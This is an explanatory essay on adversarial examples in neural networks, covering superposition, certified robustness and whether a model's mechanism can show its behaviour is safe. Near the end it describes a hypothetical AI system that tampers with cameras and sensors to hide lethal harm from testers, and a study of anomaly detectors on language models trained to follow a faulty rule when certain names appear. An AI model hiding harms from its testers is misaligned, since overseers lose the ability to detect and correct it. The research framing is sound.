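In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that interference between features causes adversarial examples in real networks. A learned bias is large enough to suppress the interference from ordinary inputs, but an attacker can cause more by choosing a combination of features that ordinary inputs never contain. In a deep network, the false readings in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can cause further interference.

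In the example, the attacker can set feature strengths directly. An attacker facing an image classifier can change only pixels, so experiments are needed to determine whether a small change can activate hundreds of overlapping features.

### Changing superposition in small models

Gorton and Lewis used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models on data of varying sparsity, from data where every feature was always present to data where each was present 10% of the time. Sparser data led to more superposition. They then attacked each model, trying to make its reconstructed features as wrong as possible. To do this, they added a little noise to the input and took one step along the gradient, with a Euclidean length 10% of the average input's.

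Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dropped when the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain this drop, but the ReLU may account for it. Activating one feature of an opposite pair pushes the other's reading below zero, which the ReLU sets to zero, so this interference can hide a feature that is present but can't make an absent one appear active.

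Changing sparsity changes the data as well as the network, so models with different sparsity were tested on different data. Gorton and Lewis think this made the effect they found smaller, because sparser inputs leave fewer active units for an attack to act through. They also changed superposition by training new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models were more robust and had less superposition than ordinarily trained ones. In the models they compared in detail, the average interference between two features was about twice as high after ordinary training as after adversarial training. An attack on the ordinary model activated many overlapping features, while an attack on the robust one activated about as few as a clean input did.

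The amount of superposition does not fully determine robustness. Adversarially trained models were often more robust than ordinary models with the same amount of superposition, so it also matters which features overlap.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* uses this toy network to test which features adversarial training removes. Its training data have 30 features with strengths of up to 6 and 70 "non-robust" ones with strengths of up to 0.2. Adversarially trained models dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training at the two highest levels dropped none. The size of the attack makes this result less surprising. At the highest sparsity, an attack of the permitted size has a length of roughly 0.9, nearly five times the strength of an active weak feature, and the network can hardly reconstruct a signal so much weaker than the attack. The experiment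 gives a clear case in which robust training frees space by dropping fragile features, but those features were fragile only because they were small, and the data have no class labels for any feature to predict.

### Active features in an image network

Nobody knows the true list of features in an image classifier, so researchers estimate it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation of a layer from a few of them. Researchers treat these directions as the layer's features.

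Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to different degrees of robustness. With the same number of directions per input, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other cause. But robust training might instead concentrate activity in fewer dimensions, which could make the activations easier to rebuild even if the features overlap as much as before.

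They also counted how many autoencoder features were active on clean and attacked images. The averages below come from 100,000 images of each kind.

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last stage, PGD nearly tripled the number of active features. Interference should have this effect, because it slightly activates many features unrelated to the image. FGSM raised the number by less than 2% in the same stage, although it had a larger relative effect in the early layers. Gorton and Lewis attribute the difference to PGD being the stronger attack. If they are right, the number should also rise for the images on which FGSM fooled the model, but they do not report that comparison.

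An autoencoder may also need many directions to rebuild an activation that is unlike those it was trained on, whether or not the network uses those directions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether autoencoder features preserve the attack's effect. They attacked images that a large vision model had classified correctly, then replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. In three of the four layers they report, accuracy on attacked images stayed at 1% or 2%, and in the other it rose to 11%. So the features an autoencoder finds are usually enough to reproduce the error, but the test does not show which of them cause it.

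In the ResNet-18 experiments, researchers tested causation in only one direction. They had no method for changing superposition directly in a real network, so they changed robustness and observed signs of a change in superposition. Adversarial training might reduce superposition and improve robustness through separate mechanisms.

### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which the correct answer is known even after an attack. Each input contains evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class has the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and computes a score for each class. When m is smaller than k, the class directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

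Three classes in two dimensions are enough to produce an adversarial example. Let the class directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71), and let the evidence for the three classes be 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1. The scores are 0.57, 0.63 and −0.04, so the network correctly picks class 2. Raising the evidence for class 3 from 0.10 to 0.15 changes the scores to 0.61, 0.59 and 0.01. The network now picks class 1, although the evidence for class 1 has not changed and class 2 still has the most evidence. If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71) instead, the same change would raise the first two scores equally, and class 2 would stay ahead of class 1.

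If W is the matrix that compresses the input, and u and v are the directions used to score the current and target classes, the most damaging small change to the input is proportional to Wᵀ(v − u). PGD found changes in nearly this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 means the same direction.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because PGD would find the direction Wᵀ(v − u) with or without superposition. PGD follows gradients, and in a linear network this direction is the gradient of the difference between the two scores.

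The comparisons between networks are more informative. When there were as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer. They then measured accuracy under attack with different numbers of classes per dimension:

| Size of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
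|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The larger number of classes cannot by itself explain the decline. A network with 10 classes in 5 dimensions got 87.2% right under attack, while one with 8 classes in 2 dimensions got only 11.1%.

The same task may explain why some attacks transfer between networks. Training tends to arrange features so that those often active together interfere little. If features are strongly correlated in the data, networks with different random starting weights end up with nearly the same arrangement, apart from rotation, and rotating the arrangement does not change the best attack. 98% of attacks transferred when correlations were strong across all classes, 33% when inputs were correlated only within pairs of classes, and 5% when inputs were independent.

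In the last case, the networks had learned the same task and the same classes, but an attack on one rarely fooled another. At least in this setting, then, attacks transfer only if the networks' shared features also overlap in the same way. Crawford and colleagues' measure would probably count most of these non-transferring examples as adversarial bugs, even though they exploit the directions the network uses for its correct answers.

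### Narrowing the last layer of image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they estimated how much the pixel changes shifted each class's score. They compared these estimates with the shifts predicted from the overlaps between class directions, leaving out the original class and the one the network switched to. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions, 0.59 when it had 5 and 0.16 when it had 10.

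Some of this correlation follows from the model's structure. Every class score is a dot product with the activations of the narrow layer, so once an attack has moved those activations, the overlaps determine its effect on all ten scores. In only two dimensions, there are few ways to move the activations towards one class and away from another. A high correlation shows that side effects on other classes follow from the overlaps, but not that the overlaps made the attack possible.

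Widening the last layer from 2 to 10 dimensions reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under a max-norm attack of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The widest network therefore kept a slightly smaller share of its clean accuracy under attack than the narrowest. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that a loss of capacity does not explain the vulnerability. The results also show that overlap in the last layer did not keep these networks vulnerable. Interference in earlier layers might have, since widening the last layer would not have removed it.

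### Robust training that adds features

If superposition causes vulnerability, one would expect adversarial training to reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it sometimes does the opposite. Their measure starts with each autoencoder feature's share p of the total activation in a layer, and defines the number of effective features as

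F = exp(−Σ p ln p)

F is 4 for four equally used features and 2.6 for four features with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives the amount of superposition, and a value above 1 means features must share units.

Adversarial training with PGD, tested at several strengths, changed the number of effective features in a network. In tasks with two classes, the number rose, at most doubling. In tasks with ten classes, it often fell, by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deep layers rose up to fourfold. This rise disappeared when the network was a quarter of the normal width.

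Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes a network drop features when space is scarce and add protective ones when it is plentiful. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis. Gorton and Lewis's toy networks had to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions, and their ResNet-18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes of photographs, compared with only ten for the same architecture on CIFAR-10. But the two groups also used different measures, and neither applied both to the same network.

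A higher count of effective features does not always mean more interference. A layer with 512 units could go from 50 effective features to 200 without any of them having to overlap. Even above one feature per unit, a network might add features while arranging them so that the overlaps do less harm. Bereska and colleagues warn that their counts depend on how the autoencoder was trained and are suitable only for comparisons. Their results contradict the simple prediction that robust networks always have less superposition, but do not show whether robust networks have less harmful interference.

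### What stays the same and what changes

In the example with 400 added features, the attack does not change the weights, the overlaps or the bias. The network computes the target feature's reading with the same formula as before, and that formula produces the false reading, so in this sense the mechanism is unchanged. But the clean input has two active features and the altered one has 402, most of them very weak. An engineer who had studied ordinary inputs might explain the target's correct reading of zero by saying that few features are active at once, so the bias is large enough to cancel their interference. That explanation fails on the altered input because many features are active at once.

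Whether the two inputs share a linear region depends on the network. The target's ReLU is off for the clean input and on for the altered one, so they lie in different regions. The network in the three-class example has no ReLUs, so a single formula covers every input, but interference still produces the wrong answer.

Before the bias and the ReLU, a feature's reading is a weighted sum, so small changes add up to cause interference in the same way as in the linearity explanation. Superposition also explains why some of the weights are there. A feature unrelated to dogs doesn't help a network detect them, but if it shares dimensions with the dog feature, it still affects that feature's reading.

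The interference account differs more from the non-robust-features account, in which an attacker changes a pattern that predicts the class in ordinary data and the network detects that pattern correctly. With interference, the network detects a feature that is not there, and the features that cause the false detection need not predict the class. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which features it overlaps with. Gorton and Lewis think, but did not test, that interference can also explain why networks learn from relabelled adversarial images, because the perturbations would contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another.

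The two accounts imply different numbers of active features inside a network. If an attack on a picture of a cat mainly adds a pattern typical of dogs, about as many features should be active as in a picture of a dog. If the attack works by interference, many more should be active. In the last stage of ResNet-18, the feature counts under PGD attacks support interference, but those under FGSM attacks do not.

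Superposition cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples. The classifier with two independent features was easy to fool even though each feature had its own input, so the two did not overlap. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. It is unclear how much of deep networks' vulnerability superposition explains.

A direct test would reduce the overlap between features throughout an image classifier, without adversarial training, and then attack the classifier. If it were as easy to fool as before, interference could not be the main cause. A second test would take an attacked image and remove the extra active features one layer at a time. If the network still gave the wrong answer with all of them gone, they would be a side effect of the attack rather than how it works.

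## What a margin adds to knowing the mechanism

An engineer can rule out adversarial examples near a particular image without knowing what causes them elsewhere. In a ReLU network, one formula gives the score throughout the linear region containing the image. A perturbation cannot change the classification if it is smaller than both the image's distance to the decision boundary given by that formula and its distance to the edge of the region.

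### Two distances

Within a region, the score has the form a·x + c, and the sum entering each hidden unit, even in deep layers, has the same form, zᵢ = vᵢ·x + cᵢ. The max-norm distances then have the same form as the margin of a linear classifier:

distance to the decision boundary: D = |score| / (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

distance to the region's edge: B = the smallest value of |zᵢ| / (|vᵢ₁| + … + |vᵢₙ|) over all hidden units i

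A change smaller than both B and D cannot alter the answer, because switching a unit takes a change of at least B and bringing the region's formula to zero takes a change of at least D. If D is the smaller distance, it is the exact margin. If B is smaller, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same only for changes smaller than B.

In the two-unit network, both units are on at the clean input (1, 0.4), and the score is −x₁ + 3x₂ = 0.2. If each coordinate can change by at most ε, the score can change by at most 4ε, so it can't reach zero until ε = 0.2/4 = 0.05. The sums entering the units are 1.4 and 0.6, and each can change by at most 2ε, so neither unit can turn off until ε = 0.6/2 = 0.3. The score formula therefore still holds at 0.05, which makes 0.05 the exact margin. The attack moved each coordinate by 0.06, slightly more than this margin.

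At the distant input (0.2, 0.5), only h₁ is on and the score is x₁ + x₂ = 0.7. By this formula, the boundary is 0.7/2 = 0.35 away. But h₂ can switch on after a change of 0.3/2 = 0.15, and the formula no longer applies once it does, so the answer is guaranteed only for changes up to 0.15. The nearest wrong answer is 0.325 away in the next region, where the score is −x₁ + 3x₂ and reaches zero at (0.525, 0.175).

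Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) proved this result for networks of any depth and for other norms in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*. With more than two classes, D is the smallest of the distances computed from the differences between the highest score and each other class's score. Singla and Feizi derived the same pair of distances for the Euclidean norm. Both distances take little compute, but in ordinary networks the nearest edge is usually so close that the guarantee covers too small a distance to be useful.

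### Training for larger regions

Croce and colleagues therefore trained networks to increase both distances. They added a penalty for each training image to the usual loss:

max(0, 1 − B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − D/γ_D)

Here γ_B and γ_D are target distances, and D is negative when the network misclassifies the image. If both targets are 0.2, the clean input of the two-unit network has a penalty of 0.75, all from the decision boundary, and the distant input has a penalty of 0.25, all from the region's edge. In practice, the penalty was averaged over several of the nearest edges and boundaries, with fewer included as training went on.

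The effect depended heavily on the type of network. On German traffic signs, a network with one hidden layer had D below B for 99.97% of test images, so its exact Euclidean margin was known for almost all of them. After ordinary training, the share was 1.12%. On Fashion-MNIST, the same change in training raised the share from 0.37% to 11.22%. For convolutional networks, the share never exceeded 0.09% on the three datasets reported.

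Large regions still help when the exact margin lies outside them, because they make other methods of proof work better. A small MNIST network trained with the full penalty had an average guaranteed Euclidean margin of 0.69. The same network trained without the region term had 0.35, although attacks needed perturbations of 1.69 on average in both cases. The network trained without the term may have been just as robust, but less of its robustness could be proved.

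The gap is wider for adversarial training. On MNIST with a max-norm limit of 0.1, Croce and colleagues found errors for only 3.0% of images in an adversarially trained convolutional network, but could not certify any image. When they combined adversarial training with their penalty, attacks found errors for 3.6% of images and the verifiers certified the rest. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A missing certificate is not evidence that a network is vulnerable, and a linear classifier with tiny margins is easy to certify but not robust.

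Exact margins can also be used to check attacks. Croce and colleagues knew the exact margins of one traffic-sign network for 12,596 images and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on them, a standard method at the time for searching for the smallest perturbation. For 2,330 of the images, the attack found a perturbation at least 10% longer than necessary.

### Bounds that cover many regions

Most useful guarantees have to hold across region boundaries. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works through the network one layer at a time, calculating the lowest and highest value each unit could take for any allowed input. Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate of the distant input by up to 0.2. The output of h₁ is then between 0.3 and 1.1. The sum entering h₂ is between −0.7 and 0.1, so its output is between 0 and 0.1. The score is therefore at least 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the attacker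 can't change the answer, whether or not h₂ switches on.

Interval bounds treat each unit separately, even when the units depend on the same input. At the clean input with a limit of 0.04, they combine the lowest value of h₁, 1.32, with the highest value of h₂, 0.68, which gives a lower bound of −0.04 for the score. But h₁ is lowest when x₁ falls and h₂ is highest when x₁ rises, so no single input produces both values, and the true minimum score is 0.04.

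Linear relaxation keeps part of this connection. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, sort the units into those that are always on within the perturbation limit, those that are always off, and those that could be either. For an undecided unit whose sum z lies between l and u, they replace the kinked ReLU with two straight lines:

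uz/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The network's output then lies between two linear functions of the input, whose extreme values are easy to calculate. At the distant input, this method guarantees a margin of 0.25, compared with about 0.217 for intervals. Weng and colleagues applied it to networks with more than 10,000 units in tens of seconds on one processor core. In networks small enough for the true margin to be calculated exactly, it was two to three times their bound.

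Exact verification considers the undecided units case by case. With a limit of 0.3, linear relaxation cannot certify the distant input, because its lower bound for the score is −0.2. Checking the two cases for h₂ separately proves that the answer is safe, because the lowest possible score is 0.1 whether h₂ stays off or comes on. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so verifiers use bounds to discard whole groups of cases at once, a strategy called branch and bound.

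Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known method is fast in the worst case. Weng and colleagues cite an early verifier that could take hours on one input to a network with 300 hidden units. They also prove that, when distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the input, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the margin unless P = NP, even if the allowed error grows with the logarithm of the number of units.

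Robust training makes verification easier in the typical case. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) finds that several kinds of robust training leave a large share of units provably unable to switch within the limit. Croce and colleagues' exact verifier, capped at two minutes per image, took almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 MNIST images for an ordinary network. For networks trained with the region penalty, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled nearly every case.

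### Lipschitz bounds and smoothing

A Lipschitz constant L limits how steep a function can be anywhere, so a change of size ε moves the score by at most Lε. Dividing the score by L gives a distance within which the output is guaranteed not to change, without examining regions. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that the smallest valid constant is NP-hard to compute, so engineers usually multiply the constants of the layers instead.

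For the two-unit network in the max norm, the first layer can double a change and the output layer can triple it, which gives L = 6. This gives a certificate of 0.033 for the clean input, whereas using the steepest slope in any region, which is 4, would give 0.05.

| Method | Guaranteed at (1, 0.4) | Guaranteed at (0.2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Input's own region | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Lipschitz bound, layer by layer | 0.033 | 0.117 |
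| Interval bounds | 0.033 | 0.217 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Exact verification | 0.05 | 0.325 |

In the Euclidean norm, the layer-by-layer product is exact for this network. The two rows of first-layer weights have equal length and are at right angles, so the first layer multiplies the length of every change by √2, whatever its direction. The output weights have a length of √5, and the product of the two, √10, is also the slope of −x₁ + 3x₂. Designers of Lipschitz networks use the same property when they build layers from orthogonal matrices, which preserve Euclidean length, so that little slack accumulates with depth.

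A Lipschitz network also needs training that pushes the winning score well above the others. A large gap between scores does not make a network robust on its own. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 gives the correct class a lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but changing the image by a Euclidean distance of about 0.07 erases that lead. The Lipschitz network in the same comparison is certified to keep its answer on that image for any change smaller than about 0.24.

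Randomised smoothing obtains a similar guarantee for any classifier by adding random noise to many copies of the input and taking a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two leading classes would win shares p and q of the votes, the certified Euclidean distance is

(σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(q))

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the distance is 0.64. The guarantee covers the voting classifier, not the original network, and it holds only with high probability because p and q come from a finite sample. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best certified results in the Euclidean norm.

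### Current figures

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying the same way under any change within the limit. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the following results for Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. Each limit is a Euclidean distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
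|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network was trained on extra images from a generative model. Without them, the best clean accuracy was 85.0%, and 73.2% of test images were certified at 36/255. The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained networks. At a limit of 1, the earlier Lipschitz network that Hu and colleagues use for comparison certified 14.2% of images.

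These limits are small. A Euclidean change of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each colour value by about two thirds of one 8-bit brightness step. A change of 1 does the same to a 224 × 224-pixel photograph. The certificate also covers attacks that concentrate the whole change on a few pixels.

Empirical accuracy counts an image as safe if known attacks fail. Brau and colleagues put the best result on CIFAR-10 at 74%, from an adversarially trained network that learned from 300 million generated images. They do not state the limit, which for this dataset is usually 8/255 in the max norm. That limit permits Euclidean changes about four times as large as the largest CIFAR-10 limit in the table, so the certified 55.8% and the empirical 74% are not directly comparable. Brau and colleagues also cite a fitted trend in which scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ training operations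 to reach a plateau near 90%, compared with about 10²¹ for the current network.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) explains that, in the max norm, certified networks still lose more accuracy than adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training uses the loss at an attacked image, which may be lower than the true worst case. Certified training can use the loss implied by interval bounds, which is never lower than the worst case and often much higher. These loose bounds have proved easier to train with than tighter ones because the resulting loss changes more smoothly as the weights change.

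Recent methods mix the two losses. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) finds that two of these mixtures perform best on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, plain interval training is still best when clean accuracy is the priority. De Palma instead trains a certifiable network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one, which improves the trade-off but does not close the gap.

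### What certificates leave out

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. In the two-unit network, the altered input (1.06, 0.34) has a score of −0.04 and both units are on, so its exact margin is 0.01. The network gives the same wrong answer for every input within that distance. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correctly classified test images, but this requires labels, which are missing from the images a network receives in use.

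The guarantee also covers only changes within the limit. If someone shifts a picture sideways by one pixel, any pixel on a sharp edge between black and white changes by the full range, so the max norm of the change is 1. A certificate for 8/255 doesn't cover this shift, even though a person would hardly notice it, and it doesn't cover a new photograph of the same object either. Certifying every test image therefore proves results only for small neighbourhoods of those images, and most of the inputs a model will meet lie outside them.

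Many tasks have no agreed measure of a small change. Brau and colleagues describe certificates for text that count how many characters or words an attacker may insert, delete or replace. The method works, but the number of edits is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Changing "now" to "not" replaces one character and can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A classifier certified to give the same answer after any one edit would therefore be wrong about some of the edited sentences.

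Large language models raise a further difficulty because they use attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different parts of their input. Attention multiplies functions of the input together, so its slope has no upper limit and it has no Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed replacements that do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks. Hu and colleagues built a certified network with two billion parameters by replacing attention with simple shifts that mix information between parts of the image. Their result shows that certified networks can be large, but it doesn't certify the large models already in use.

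Finally, the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) looked for cases where rounding had made the computed margin slightly too large, by searching for inputs at almost exactly the certified distance. Even linear classifiers, whose margin has an exact formula, were vulnerable. On MNIST, the attack broke certificates for up to 23% of images when ordinary software measured the size of the perturbation, but for at most 0.16% when they counted only perturbations provably within the certified distance. They also tested a standard verifier on 9,671 adversarial examples for an ordinary small network. For 1,531 of them, it wrongly certified that the network was robust out to the adversarial example's distance.

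In one of their examples the error was in the thirteenth decimal place, so the true margin was almost as large as claimed. But subtracting a small safety allowance does not always work, because the errors grow with the number and size of the values. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier that they could still attack after reducing its certified distance by 0.1. They solve this by replacing each number in the calculation with an interval that certainly contains the true value and reporting the lowest resulting margin. For random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero.

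Mistakes in the software can do more damage than rounding. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that declared 98.42% of MNIST test images robust at a Euclidean limit of 1.58, although attacks found more adversarial examples within that limit than the certificates allowed. They also warn that a common method of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below. If the calculation stops early, the estimate is too small and every certificate that depends on it is too large.

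## The inference from mechanism to safe behaviour, premise by premise

Engineers may want to infer safe behaviour from a model's mechanism when no certificate covers an input. This inference has three premises. The first is that mechanism M behaved safely on the tested inputs, the second is that M also handles the new input, and the third is that if M behaves safely on the tested inputs, it behaves safely on every input it handles. Adversarial examples count mainly against the third premise, but the first two are also harder to establish than they seem.

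### Premise 1: M behaved safely in tests

Tests show how a mechanism behaves on some inputs but don't limit how it can behave on others. Suppose a model passes n tests drawn at random from the inputs it will receive in use. If its failure rate is p, its chance of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A million passes therefore rule out failure rates above about three in a million, with 95% confidence. A model with a failure rate just below that would still fail almost 3,000 times in a billion uses.

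Even this bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. An attacker who knows the weights of the 784-pixel logistic model can find an error in one step that random changes to the input would in practice never reveal.

Test data can also contain a cue from the training data that later disappears. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, added one marker pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position indicated the class. A ResNet trained on these images classified them all correctly but misclassified 73.8% of test digits without the marker. In another version, each class had its own background texture, and the error rate reached 87.8% when the researchers paired digits and textures at random. Tests with the same cues as the training data would probably not have revealed these failures.

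Finally, testers have to recognise unsafe behaviour. Labels make this easy for image classifiers. In his interview with Filan, Mark Xu imagines a much harder case, in which an AI system has killed everyone but tampered with every camera and heartbeat sensor so that people still appear healthy. If a system could hide smaller harms this way during testing, a clean record would show only that the results looked safe.

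### Premise 2: M handles the new input

If M is the network's weights, premise 2 is true of every input. Under most other definitions of M, nobody can check the premise until the input arrives. A monitor can compare how the network processes each new input with how it processes trusted ones, but engineers deciding whether to release a model have to predict which mechanism it will use on future inputs.

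The check also requires a method for comparing mechanisms. For linear regions, comparing two activation patterns gives an exact result, but in a deep network almost every new input falls in an untested region. For paths, features and explanations, the result depends on thresholds and other choices, and the method may miss a real difference.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The detectors learned what normal processing looks like from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used harder questions and different names.

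The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. "Best" is the highest result for any detector and layer, chosen after the test, so it is optimistic.

| Task | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
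| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

No detector worked well across all tasks and both models. Some were perfect on arithmetic. On sentiment, the average detector did no better than guessing, even though both models had learned to treat the two groups of names differently. The population results may partly reflect a flaw in the data, because the share of questions whose right answer was "true" differed greatly between the easy and hard sets.

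Using several detectors does not necessarily help. Detectors based on the models' activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their results, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Johnston and colleagues also found that using more names made detection harder on Mistral for almost every task. This suggests that detectors in earlier versions of the experiment had partly recognised the name "Alice" rather than a different way of reasoning.

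### Premise 3: what M does safely in tests, it does safely everywhere

An adversarial example can refute premise 3 by sharing M with either the clean input it came from or ordinary inputs of the class that the network wrongly chooses. Suppose a path in the two-unit network consists of the units whose removal changes the answer. The clean input (1, 0.4) then has the path h₁ and the altered input (1.06, 0.34) has the path h₂, so this pair does not refute the premise. But the input (1, −0.5), with a score of −2.5, also has the path h₂. If the right answer for that input is negative, the same path gives a right answer there and a wrong one at the altered input.

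In the table, "proved" means a calculation gives a counterexample in a linear or constructed model, and "measured" means researchers found one in a trained deep network.

| What M is | Linear and constructed models | Trained deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Refutation proved | Refutation measured |
| Linear region | Refutation proved | Measured in some cases, though attacks usually leave the region |
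| Path | Refutation proved | Only conceivable, since measured paths tend to differ |
| Features and their weights | Refutation proved | Partly measured |
| Explanation of the output | Refutation proved for some explanations | Only conceivable |

Every adversarial example refutes the premise for weights, because an attack on the input doesn't change the weights. The evidence against the premise for linear regions includes Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression, a linear model trained on real digits, and the cases where Croce and Hein found the closest adversarial example in the same region as the clean image.

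The evidence for features is indirect. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiments show that many perturbations contain patterns that also help classify clean images. The experiments do not give a full list of a network's features or show that the network combines them the same way on attacked images. Some attacks may also work through interference or quirks that no list of predictive features would include.

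The two-feature classifier is a counterexample for explanations, because the same explanation, "Feature 2 has a negative value and a weight of 40", accounts for its right answers on most clean negative inputs and its wrong answers on altered positive ones. Nobody has completely explained a large image network's outputs, so the equivalent claim about such a network remains untested.

A defender of the inference could keep premise 3 by including the outside cause in the explanation. On clean images feature 2 is negative because of what the picture shows, and on altered images it is negative because an attacker changed it, so the two explanations differ. But this makes premise 2 very hard to check, because the classifier receives only the feature values, and its internals may contain no trace of how those values came about.

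### How finely to define M

The same trade-off applies to every definition of M. A coarse definition, such as "same weights", covers many new inputs but allows wrong answers on some of them. A finer definition excludes more of the wrong answers, but also more of the inputs that engineers wanted to learn about.

At the finest level, two inputs count as sharing a mechanism only if every hidden unit has the same value for both. The network must then give both the same output. This guarantee covers only inputs whose differences the network ignores from its first layer onwards, and it does not ensure that the shared output is right for both.

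The two-unit network has such inputs. At both (0.2, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.6), h₁ is 0.7 and h₂ is 0, so the network gives them the same output. If the right answer is positive at the first and negative at the second, the network must get one of them wrong. A certificate would not reveal this. The exact margin at (0.2, 0.5) is 0.325 and the second input is 0.1 away, so the certificate guarantees that the network will give the wrong answer at the second input.

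### Different pictures with the same scores

Jacobsen and colleagues found something similar in image networks. They built a network that discards no information, so that they could run it backwards from its final numbers to an image. The first 1,000 of these numbers are the scores for the ImageNet classes, and only these scores determine the predicted class. The network misclassified 29.5% of validation photographs, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, so its accuracy was normal for an image classifier.

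They combined the 1,000 scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another, then ran the invertible network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first. They found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152, which is not invertible, by adjusting an image until its scores nearly matched those of an unrelated picture.

In a simpler test, where the right answer is beyond dispute, a network had to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet Jacobsen and colleagues could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer.

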